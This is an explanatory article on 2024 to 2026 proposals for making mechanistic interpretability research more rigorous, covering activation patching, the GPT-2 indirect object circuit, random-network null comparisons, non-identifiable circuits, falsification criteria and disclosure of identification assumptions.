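# Proposals to make interpretability research more rigorous, 2024 to 2026

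## What interpretability studies claim and how they test it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and nobody can explain that behaviour just by reading the numbers. Mechanistic interpretability looks for this explanation in the network's internal computations. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a narrow use of the term, which requires a causal claim about what happens between input and output, and a broad use, which covers any study of a model's internals.

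Between 2024 and 2026, several researchers argued that interpretability studies claimed more than their tests supported. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent calls for falsifiable claims that other teams can reproduce. Understanding these calls requires knowing what a typical study does.

### The basic methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. During this computation, its internal parts produce intermediate numbers called activations.

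Some methods only read the activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a property from them, such as whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about tense, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) propose using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active "features" out of many thousands. Ideally each feature matches one recognisable thing, such as the names of cities, and is rarely active on anything else. Barez and colleagues caution that many of these features may be illusory or play no causal role.

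Other methods change the activations and measure what happens to the output. Ablation removes a component's activation, or replaces it with zeros or an average, to see what the model can no longer do. If a model stops closing brackets once a component is removed, that component mattered for closing them. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change the output. For example, researchers might add a direction that separates cheerful from gloomy text to make the output more cheerful.

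Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks.

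*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why patching is more selective than ablation. Patching changes only the information that differs between the two prompts, while zeroing an activation removes everything in it, including the language of the sentence and the fact that a place name should follow. With activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same experiment would locate where the model represents the language and leave the information about the landmark unchanged.

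Researchers use many such experiments to assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they believe produces one behaviour. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network computes. In practice, researchers measure this by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output.

### The indirect object circuit

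*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* grades the result against a list of validity criteria and describes it as the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field.

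The team first tested the model on 100,000 sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two names' scores was 3.56 logits (the raw values that the model converts into probabilities). This measure is generous because it ignores every word except the two names. The indirect object's average probability was only 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of that paper's own prompts correctly.

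The team then intervened on the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one token's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each. For each head, the team took the activation from a matching sentence with three unrelated names and patched it into the run on the original sentence, letting the change travel only along the direct route to the output. A few heads in late layers had much larger effects than the rest, and patching any one of three of them sharply reduced the gap between "Mary" and "John".

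Those three heads drew mostly on the position of "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they draw on. To check this, the researchers used the heads' weights to compute what each would output for a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name mover heads. They then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and then for the heads that influence those.

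Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out a procedure a person could follow: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect the repeated name, others reduce the attention that "name mover" heads pay to it, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. To test the full circuit, the team ablated the heads outside it by replacing their activations with averages over sentences with three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the original gap between the model's scores for the two names.

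### From a changed output to a mechanism

The 99.3% figure is an observation. Patching a late head is an intervention, and the resulting drop in the gap supports a causal claim about that head on those sentences. "The model discards the repeated name and outputs the other" is a broader claim about how the heads work together. No single measurement shows this. Wang and colleagues inferred it from many measurements, and another explanation might fit them equally well.

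Their own paper shows how the inference can go wrong. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. In general, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching activations from a working run into a failing one shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching in the other direction shows what is necessary to maintain it. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, neither is necessary, so an experiment that breaks them one at a time will detect neither.

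Faithfulness has a similar weakness, since a smaller circuit without the backup heads matched the full model's gap to within 0.1, at least as closely as the published circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. The published circuit did well on completeness when the team removed heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found some that made the circuit's gap differ from the model's by as much as 3.09, most of the original gap of 3.56, which means the circuit leaves out something the model uses. The team reported this failure and said they had skipped checks on two classes of heads for lack of time.

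The faithfulness score may also be unreliable for choosing between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered published circuits to make pairs of equal size, then checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduced the model's answers on unseen prompts. For the indirect object task, the worse circuit scored higher in 6.1% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 24.7% when they were averages, as in the 2022 study. The 6.1% is the cleaner figure because Geng and colleagues always used activations from other prompts to measure how well a circuit reproduced the answers, so part of the 24.7% may come from the difference between the two ablation methods.

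The choice of sentences also limits the conclusion. If the second sentence swaps the two names throughout, "John" becomes the indirect object but appears where "Mary" did. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between the two sentences then traces which name is the indirect object but not its position. More generally, a patching result provides no evidence about prompts unlike the ones in the experiment.

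One test in the 2022 paper goes beyond the original sentences. If the model finds its answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When the researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is decent evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition, but much weaker evidence for these particular 26 heads. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the trick without the circuit.

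### Exploratory and confirmatory research

In exploratory research, researchers look for hypotheses, while in confirmatory research they test a hypothesis they fixed beforehand. Heimersheim and Nanda apply this distinction to patching. In exploratory work, they patch components one at a time to see which are involved. In confirmatory work, they patch many at once to check that a proposed circuit covers everything the task needs. They recommend narrow variations between prompts for exploring and wide ones for confirming.

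Other sciences also require a hypothesis to come before the data that test it. *Preregistration of exploratory research*, a paper on biomedical studies, calls it a logical fallacy to generate and test a hypothesis on the same data. Anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some that arose by chance, and the data that suggested a pattern can hardly contradict it. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that hindsight alone can lead honest researchers to present an exploratory finding as a prediction, which results in too much confidence in it.

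By this stricter standard the indirect object study is mostly exploratory. The team found the heads and measured the circuit's faithfulness on sentences from the same templates, and published no score that would have led them to reject the circuit. The copying check and the doubled "Mary" come closer to confirmation, since either could have failed. Mechanistic Validity reaches a similar verdict: the claim makes concrete predictions, but the researchers did not register them in advance, and the exclusion of rival explanations remains weak or untested. (Later teams have put the circuit through formal tests.)

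Exploratory studies are legitimate, and the 2022 paper is unusually frank about its gaps, but readers need to be able to tell whether a result is exploratory or confirmatory. Sharkey and colleagues describe how circuit researchers repeatedly guess at an explanation and run custom experiments until they are satisfied, then usually publish only the final version. They add that the field has often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. *Position* (2024) argues that most empirical research in machine learning as a whole passes for confirmatory when it is exploratory, and asks for more of both kinds.

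### An older complaint and five reforms

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already argued that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. One of their examples was the saliency map, a heatmap that marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's decision, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reset networks' parameters to random values and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that has no access to the network. Edges look meaningful to people, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected anything the network had learned.

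The other case concerned single neurons. Researchers had found one in a text model, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. Ablating it in later work had minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos also considered ablation inconclusive, because removing a neuron from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron.

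Their remedy was to sharpen the hypothesis, and they showed how with neurons that respond to one particular feature, such as curves:

1. "Such neurons are the foundation of the network's function" is very weak, because nobody can say what would count against "foundation".
2. A weak version predicts only that such neurons exist.
3. A better one predicts that ablating them lowers the network's accuracy.
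4. The strong version predicts how the damage will vary: accuracy on round objects should fall in proportion to how selective the ablated neurons are for curves. It also names a rival. If the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, then removing those patterns should do more harm than removing single neurons.

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to start from intuition and then test it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to this standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But it finds that this work still lacks clear criteria for success or failure.

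The proposals of 2024 to 2026 turn the general complaint into five practices:

- A falsification criterion is a result, named in advance, that would count against the claim.
- Pre-registration means recording hypotheses, analysis and decision rules, with a date, before seeing the data, as *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* requires for its predictions.
- Statistical tests ask whether a finding exceeds what chance, or a network with random weights, would produce, and they put a margin of error on results that, according to Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, researchers usually give as a single estimate.
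- Baselines are simpler rival methods that get the same task and the same budget.
- Benchmarks, such as *MIB* (2025), are fixed public tasks and scores on which researchers compare different methods.

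## The argument for treating explanations as statistical inferences

The five practices could pass for a list of good habits, but one paper derives most of them from a single idea. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat an explanation of a neural network as a statistical estimate, open to the same errors as any other estimate. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

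1. Researchers infer explanations from a finite set of measurements.
2. Standard methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.
3. Several incompatible explanations often fit the measurements equally well.
4. A claim about a network therefore needs a computational null (a system that lacks the claimed mechanism, analysed in the same way), a measure of uncertainty and a stated scope.

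### Explanations come from finite data

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight in a neural network, observe every activation exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly. Because there is no measurement noise, statistics may seem out of place in interpretability research.

The uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs and interventions. The claim that a circuit identifies indirect objects is meant to hold for a whole class of sentences, but researchers have tested it on only some of them. Another sample might have produced a different score or a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two limits. Researchers ask a limited number of questions about a network, such as what happens when they patch a given head, and they use a limited number of inputs to answer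 each question. An interpretability method is therefore a statistical estimator, like the average of an opinion poll, and its results vary from sample to sample.

This premise is hard to dispute. It is also the least worrying of the three, since running a network on more sentences usually takes little compute.

### The salmon and the random network

The paper's title refers to a brain-scan study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Their software divided the scanned volume into 8,064 small cubes, or voxels, and tested each for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold that a voxel with no real response would pass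 one time in a thousand.

With 8,064 tests, we would expect about eight false alarms by chance. A correction for multiple comparisons requires stronger evidence from each test when there are more tests. After two standard corrections, no voxel remained significant, even when the researchers loosened the permitted error rate to 25%.

Méloux and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment. They replaced the weights of BERT, a language model from Google, with random ones, ran the model on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They computed the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most, and found several that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe trained on the same averages also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training data better than chance.

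Correcting for multiple comparisons solves only part of this problem. It would remove correlations that arose by chance from searching through many components, just as it does when searching through many voxels. It wouldn't remove the probe's success, because the probe was tested on unseen sentences. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a sentence containing "dreadful" remains distinguishable from one containing "delightful". The probe has found real information about the sentence, but this doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment. In a larger version with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies.

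The analogy with the salmon is looser than the title suggests, because the fish contributed only noise, while a random network passes on much of the information in its input.

The same issue affects sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it and then checking how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that destroyed the structure of the text by giving each word a new random code every time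 it appeared.

Heap and colleagues suggest a charitable explanation for their result. Text is already sparse, because any given word or topic is rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. An autoencoder that recovers it would then be accurately describing the little that the network does. Training evidently does add something that the usual scores miss. Heap and colleagues found that in trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks most stay tied to one token or a few.

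Methods that intervene on the network have the same problem. According to Méloux and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching the steps of an algorithm to a network's activations can, in general, find a match even in a random network.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

The clearest evidence that rival explanations can fit the same behaviour comes from very small networks, where researchers can check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

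The neurons in each of those circuits could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. A search in the opposite direction started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 groups of neurons whose states perfectly track an algorithm's steps under intervention, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But more than one algorithm still fit the XOR network perfectly.

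Language models are a different matter, and nobody can enumerate their circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs indirect object identification with everything outside it set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections. This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. They share 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. (Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46.)

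Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active in the intact model, unlike the backup heads in the 2022 study of the task, which stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the name movers.

Their test was lenient, though. A circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and a circuit of just three connections did this for 86.7% of prompts. Using another search method, they compared this kind of goal with a stricter one, which was to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. With the stricter goal, the lowest overlap between circuits from different runs rose from 6.4% to 34%. Some of the multiplicity therefore comes from using lenient criteria.

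Two circuits with different connections may also be the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying an earlier token, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. Connections that appeared only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the circuit search picks one of many interchangeable subsets.

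*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models. Several different groups could often produce the same answer when the model was uncertain about it, but less often when the model was confident. Rival explanations in real models are thus well documented, but how much they disagree varies, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

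### Queries, allowed explanations and error

Méloux and colleagues propose a common description of what interpretability studies do. An interpretability task has three parts:

- A set of queries about the network, with a weight for each. "What is the output on this sentence?" is a query, and so is "what would the output be if this head's activation came from another sentence?"
- A set of allowed explanations, such as all circuits made of attention heads, or all linear probes.
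- A measure of error, which compares the explanation's answer to a query with the network's actual answer.

The quality of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the queries:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the weighted set of queries, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's answer to query $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ is the measure of error. For a probe, the queries concern a property of the input, and the error is the rate of wrong classifications. For a circuit, the queries concern the output after ablating everything outside the circuit, and the error is the gap between the circuit's output and the full model's.

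A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, leaving aside differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on both the task and the network, so the same network can be identifiable under one set of queries but not under another.

The framework lets Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a study can fail:

- Estimation error comes from the finite sample. The explanation that looks best on these sentences isn't the one that would look best on all of them.
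- Misspecification means that no allowed explanation answers the queries well. If a network stores a property in a curved pattern, every linear probe for it will do badly.
- Non-identifiability means that several allowed explanations tie for best.
- A mismatch between quantity and claim means that the study measured one thing and concluded another. The effect of patching a head is well defined and measurable. That the head is where the mechanism resides is a further claim, which the effect alone cannot establish.

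More data reduces only estimation error. The paper attributes most of the field's problems to non-identifiability, which seems too strong. The error in its own opening example is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. The probe on the random BERT correctly measured how much information about sentiment the activations contain, and the mistake was to interpret this as something the network had learned.

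### Two pathways that each suffice

A network can have several pathways that each produce the same behaviour on their own, which philosophers call overdetermination. Méloux and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which an input X is either 0 or 1 and two components, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

The four candidate circuits are A and B together, A alone, B alone, and neither. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and comparing its output with the network's. With B set to 0, A still carries the input to the output, so A alone matches the network perfectly. B alone does too, for the same reason, and so do A and B together. Only the empty circuit fails, when X is 1. Testing more inputs can't distinguish between the other three explanations, because X has only two values and all three circuits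 are correct on both.

Researchers need a different kind of query to distinguish the circuits. Suppose that X is 0 and they force A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B would output 0 because it leaves out A. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way.

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
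| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the network in every column. Forcing A to 1 amounts to patching in its activation from a run where X was 1, so researchers already know how to do this experiment.

The example also supports a general rule. When at least one allowed explanation is exactly right, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but cannot enlarge it. A researcher who has several perfect explanations therefore cannot narrow them to one by removing queries.

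Underspecification, the counterpart of overdetermination, occurs when the allowed explanations are so flexible that many fit the same observations. The main remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting how complex a probe can be. Méloux and colleagues concede that large networks are harder than the toy case, because the redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

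### What researchers should report

The argument calls for comparison with a null because similar findings can turn up in random networks, error margins because data are finite, and a statement of what remains undecided because rival explanations can also work. A null is the easiest of these to provide, and Méloux and colleagues call it "a very low bar". It identifies findings that would turn up in any network of the same design, but it cannot help researchers choose between two circuits that both work.

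Proposals to treat explanations as statistical inferences ask researchers to state the behaviour and inputs under study, the queries, the allowed explanations and the measure of error. Researchers should also report how much error the best explanation leaves, how much the answer varies across samples and analysis choices, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal. If several explanations tie, they should report all of them. For example, if the usual test on a toy model shows that either of two pathways suffices, researchers should report that result, because naming one pathway as the mechanism would be arbitrary.

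Exploratory studies are exempt from these requirements. In other studies, researchers don't have to write out the formula, as long as they could state its terms if asked. The added computation is modest, since much of the work reuses stored activations and some nulls take a single run of the network.

Researchers using the framework choose the task themselves. Méloux and colleagues deny that a network has a single correct explanation independent of anyone's purpose, but they hold that there is a fact about which explanation does best on a given task. They also admit that a researcher can pick a task on which a favourite explanation wins. As a safeguard, they propose that researchers disclose their choice of task, so that readers can see, for instance, that a study compared only two algorithms and assumed that one of them was right.

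### How far the replication crisis is a guide

Méloux and colleagues compare interpretability to psychology during its replication crisis, when many published findings turned out to be false positives produced by questionable research practices. Psychologists responded with pre-registration, larger samples and corrections for multiple tests.

The comparison partly holds, because interpretability researchers also choose among many prompts, ablation methods, metrics and thresholds, and can do so after seeing results. They can also make an error that Bennett and colleagues discuss in the journal version of the salmon study. If researchers select voxels because they correlate with a task, and then report that correlation from the same data, it will be too high, even if they correct for multiple comparisons. A team runs the same risk if it selects attention heads by their effect on some sentences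 and then reports the circuit's faithfulness on the same sentences.

In other ways, interpretability researchers are better off than psychologists. A psychologist who doubts a result has to recruit new participants, who will differ from the old ones. With an open model and published code, an interpretability researcher can repeat the experiment exactly, extend it to thousands of new inputs and intervene on any component, so there is little excuse for small samples.

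But exact repetition can also be falsely reassuring, because results can replicate perfectly even when the explanation is non-identifiable. A hundred teams could run the same search on the toy network, all report that A alone is the circuit, all measure perfect faithfulness, and all miss B.

The problem in the salmon study, uncorrected multiple comparisons, was also much easier to solve. Bennett and colleagues counted 490 brain-scan studies published in five journals in 2008, and 347 of them had made the correction. Every major software package already included the option, so the other researchers only had to use it. Non-identifiability has no such ready-made solution, because researchers have to devise an experiment that can distinguish between the competing explanations. Psychology's reforms are therefore a good model for dealing with flexible analysis and small samples, but a poor one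 for non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the most fundamental problem.

### Better methods, real mechanisms and simplicity

One objection is that these problems belong to particular methods, and that better methods will fix them. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far have been statistical: probes of limited complexity, comparisons with random networks, and tests of autoencoders on held-out data. Researchers introduced these fixes one method at a time, and a common framework would help researchers apply them consistently. This reply is persuasive, but the two positions are closer than they seem. Forcing A to 1 in the toy network, for example, is simply a better experiment, and someone could have thought of it without statistics.

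Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a form of realism about mechanisms, the view that a network runs a particular algorithm and the researcher's job is to find it. They argue that a network that has learned to generalise contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour in its internal steps. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its steps match the network's. This is a stricter standard than the usual faithfulness score, which compares only outputs. Defenders of the statistical view can reply that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because they can claim to have found the true algorithm only if the evidence rules out the others. Both sides can cite the toy case, because there is a fact about which components matter and the usual test fails to find it.

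Pragmatists ask why an explanation has to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. Méloux and colleagues take this objection seriously in their XOR study. They note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons* is broadly pragmatist, but argues that usefulness needs the same checks. If an explanation of a random network would score as well on a practical task, the score is not evidence of insight into the trained network.

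The last objection is that scientists have always faced rival theories that fit the data, and have chosen between them on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, develop this idea for interpretability. They start from an awkward case, in which two teams published explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task, both apparently valid and inconsistent with each other. To choose between such rivals, they compile a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give the most weight to three:

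- Simplicity.
- Fruitfulness, which is success in predicting data that played no part in forming the explanation.
- Being hard to vary. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. One that its defenders can easily patch to fit any new result lacks it.

By these standards, circuits are accurate and falsifiable, but each tends to explain a single task and relies on no general law. Sparse autoencoders risk being too easy to vary, since some of their features hardly affect the network's output and researchers often add more features without a clear reason.

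An explanation's simplicity can be measured by how few entities it posits, how few bits it takes to describe, or how short a program can output it, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that the choice matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, where replacing the usual measure, the number of active features, with description length stopped unwanted splitting of features and made the explanation unique.

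That is a success for the virtues, and Méloux and colleagues accept them as a legitimate way to narrow the allowed explanations, but deny that they always leave just one. In the XOR study, preferring sparser circuits did not narrow the explanations to one, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify an entirely different account. In the toy network, A alone and B alone are mirror images, so any measure of simplicity that treats the two components alike gives them the same score.

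In the toy case, a preference for simplicity would rule out the circuit that matches the network under every intervention, because that circuit is the largest of the four. Fruitfulness is a better criterion here, because predicting the result of forcing A to 1 is a new test that only some of the circuits pass. But a researcher who relies on fruitfulness has to run that test, and running such tests is the point of the statistical argument.

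## Falsification criteria

Even when an experiment can distinguish between two explanations, researchers can still explain away the result. A falsification criterion makes this harder by requiring them to name, before the experiment, the test, the results that would count against their claim, and the claim they would then give up.

One claim about GPT-2 small is that it finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name. A falsification criterion for this claim might be: "We will add a second mention of 'Mary' to 1,000 new sentences. If the model picks the wrong name in fewer than 5% of them, we will drop the claim." Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2022, and the model picked the wrong name 23.4% of the time, so the claim would have passed easily. But they hadn't said beforehand what error rate would be too low to support the claim.

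Papers often contain things that resemble a criterion:

- A validation score, such as the indirect object circuit's 87%, measures how well an explanation does, but by itself it sets no level that would count as failure.
- In a robustness check, researchers repeat the analysis with other prompts, random seeds or ablation methods. The check becomes a criterion only if they say how large a change would sink the claim.
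- In a limitations paragraph, researchers admit what they haven't tested, as the 2022 team did for two classes of heads. This is useful to readers, but no result could contradict it.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls a claim falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. A claim can meet this condition even if nobody has said which result would disprove it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which set numerical thresholds before analyzing small transformers, explains that if no threshold is set, researchers can weaken a claim from "the circuit performs the task" to "the circuit contributes to the task" without reporting a failure.

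As Leavitt and Morcos argued, the claim also has to be specific enough to be proved false. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs AI agents to state what a component computes, which tokens it works on and what it contributes to later steps. "This head matters for names" meets none of these requirements. "This head attends to the unrepeated name and raises that name's score" would be false if the head attended to something else or did not raise that score.

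### Severe tests

A criterion is of little use if a false claim would probably pass it. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They use the idea of a severe test, which cognitive neuroscientists had recently taken from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if it would probably refute the hypothesis if the hypothesis were wrong. Interpretability researchers should therefore ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent.

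Neuroscientists have often found a brain area that affects a behaviour and treated this as an explanation, without saying what the area does. Vilas and colleagues see the same habit in studies that locate influential neurons or circuits. Their running example is factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". One hypothesis is that MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each token position separately) retrieve facts about France while processing the word "France". It predicts that some vectors in a block's first weight matrix respond strongly to "France", and that the matching vectors in the second matrix promote associated words such as "Paris". This is a good test only if the prediction differs both from what researchers would expect of an untrained network and from what they would expect if a rival mechanism were responsible.

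A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a method reports a circuit in 95% of networks that have the mechanism and in 80% of networks that lack it. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds that the mechanism is present by the ratio of these rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{absent})} = \frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.19$$

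A researcher who was 50% confident that a network has the mechanism should become only about 54% confident after a positive result. If the method reported a circuit in just 5% of the networks that lack the mechanism, the same result would multiply the odds by 19 and raise the researcher's confidence to 95%.

The original method is fairly good at ruling out a mechanism but poor at confirming one, though it will rarely give a negative result. It misses the mechanism in 5% of networks that have it and correctly reports nothing in 20% of those that lack it, so a negative result divides the odds that the mechanism is present by four. A researcher who considered the mechanism 50% likely should lower that estimate to 20%.

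Repeating the test may not help. Multiplying the odds by 19 would take 18 independent positive results, and repeated runs on the same network aren't independent, because whatever caused one false positive will probably cause another.

Most studies report how often a method finds a mechanism that is present, but not how often it reports one that is absent. In its *measurement theory*, Mechanistic Validity compares this to praising a smoke detector that rings for everything because it never misses a fire. To estimate the false positive rate, Vilas and colleagues recommend testing methods on systems whose design is already known. Networks with random weights are the easiest to obtain, but they aren't the hardest test. A method might correctly find nothing in a random network and still report the mechanism in a trained network that solves the task another way.

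Some tests can hardly fail. Unrestricted matching of algorithms to activations, for example, succeeds even on random networks. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes using theories of the sounds and forms of words to restrict which matches count, so that a search can fail to find one.

### Validation is not identification

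Even a high score on a well-designed test doesn't establish what caused it. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification." A validation metric records what changed when researchers intervened, but that change singles out the proposed mechanism only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. For example, patching an attention head may change a model's answer, but the change supports the proposed circuit only if the effect didn't travel through some other pathway.

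Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect normally states the assumptions behind it. None of the 30 interpretability papers in their larger audit had a section for such assumptions. Their protocol has five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy that supports the claim.
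3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a direct test, an analysis of how the conclusions would change if it were false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Research on sparse autoencoders is an example of work done without such a list. Steering with a feature can show that it affects behaviour, but many researchers also assumed that features couldn't be broken down further. Lin and Liu cite 2025 experiments by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that features from larger autoencoders broke down into combinations of features from smaller ones. Papers that relied on the assumption hadn't stated it, so they didn't specify what to conclude if it failed.

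Authors could paste the same assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu reply that reviewer guidance should distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. That may be difficult, because even with a written rubric, their own coders often disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations counted as disclosure.

The fourth requirement is more effective if authors state a numerical threshold, as in "We would withdraw the claim if restoring omitted heads changed more than 5% of the circuit's answers." That statement is specific to one circuit and another team can check it, whereas "We assume that the circuit is complete" would fit any paper. But the protocol accepts such a statement even if nobody runs the test. Authors can also avoid the protocol entirely by not using causal language, though for many papers the weaker wording would be more accurate.

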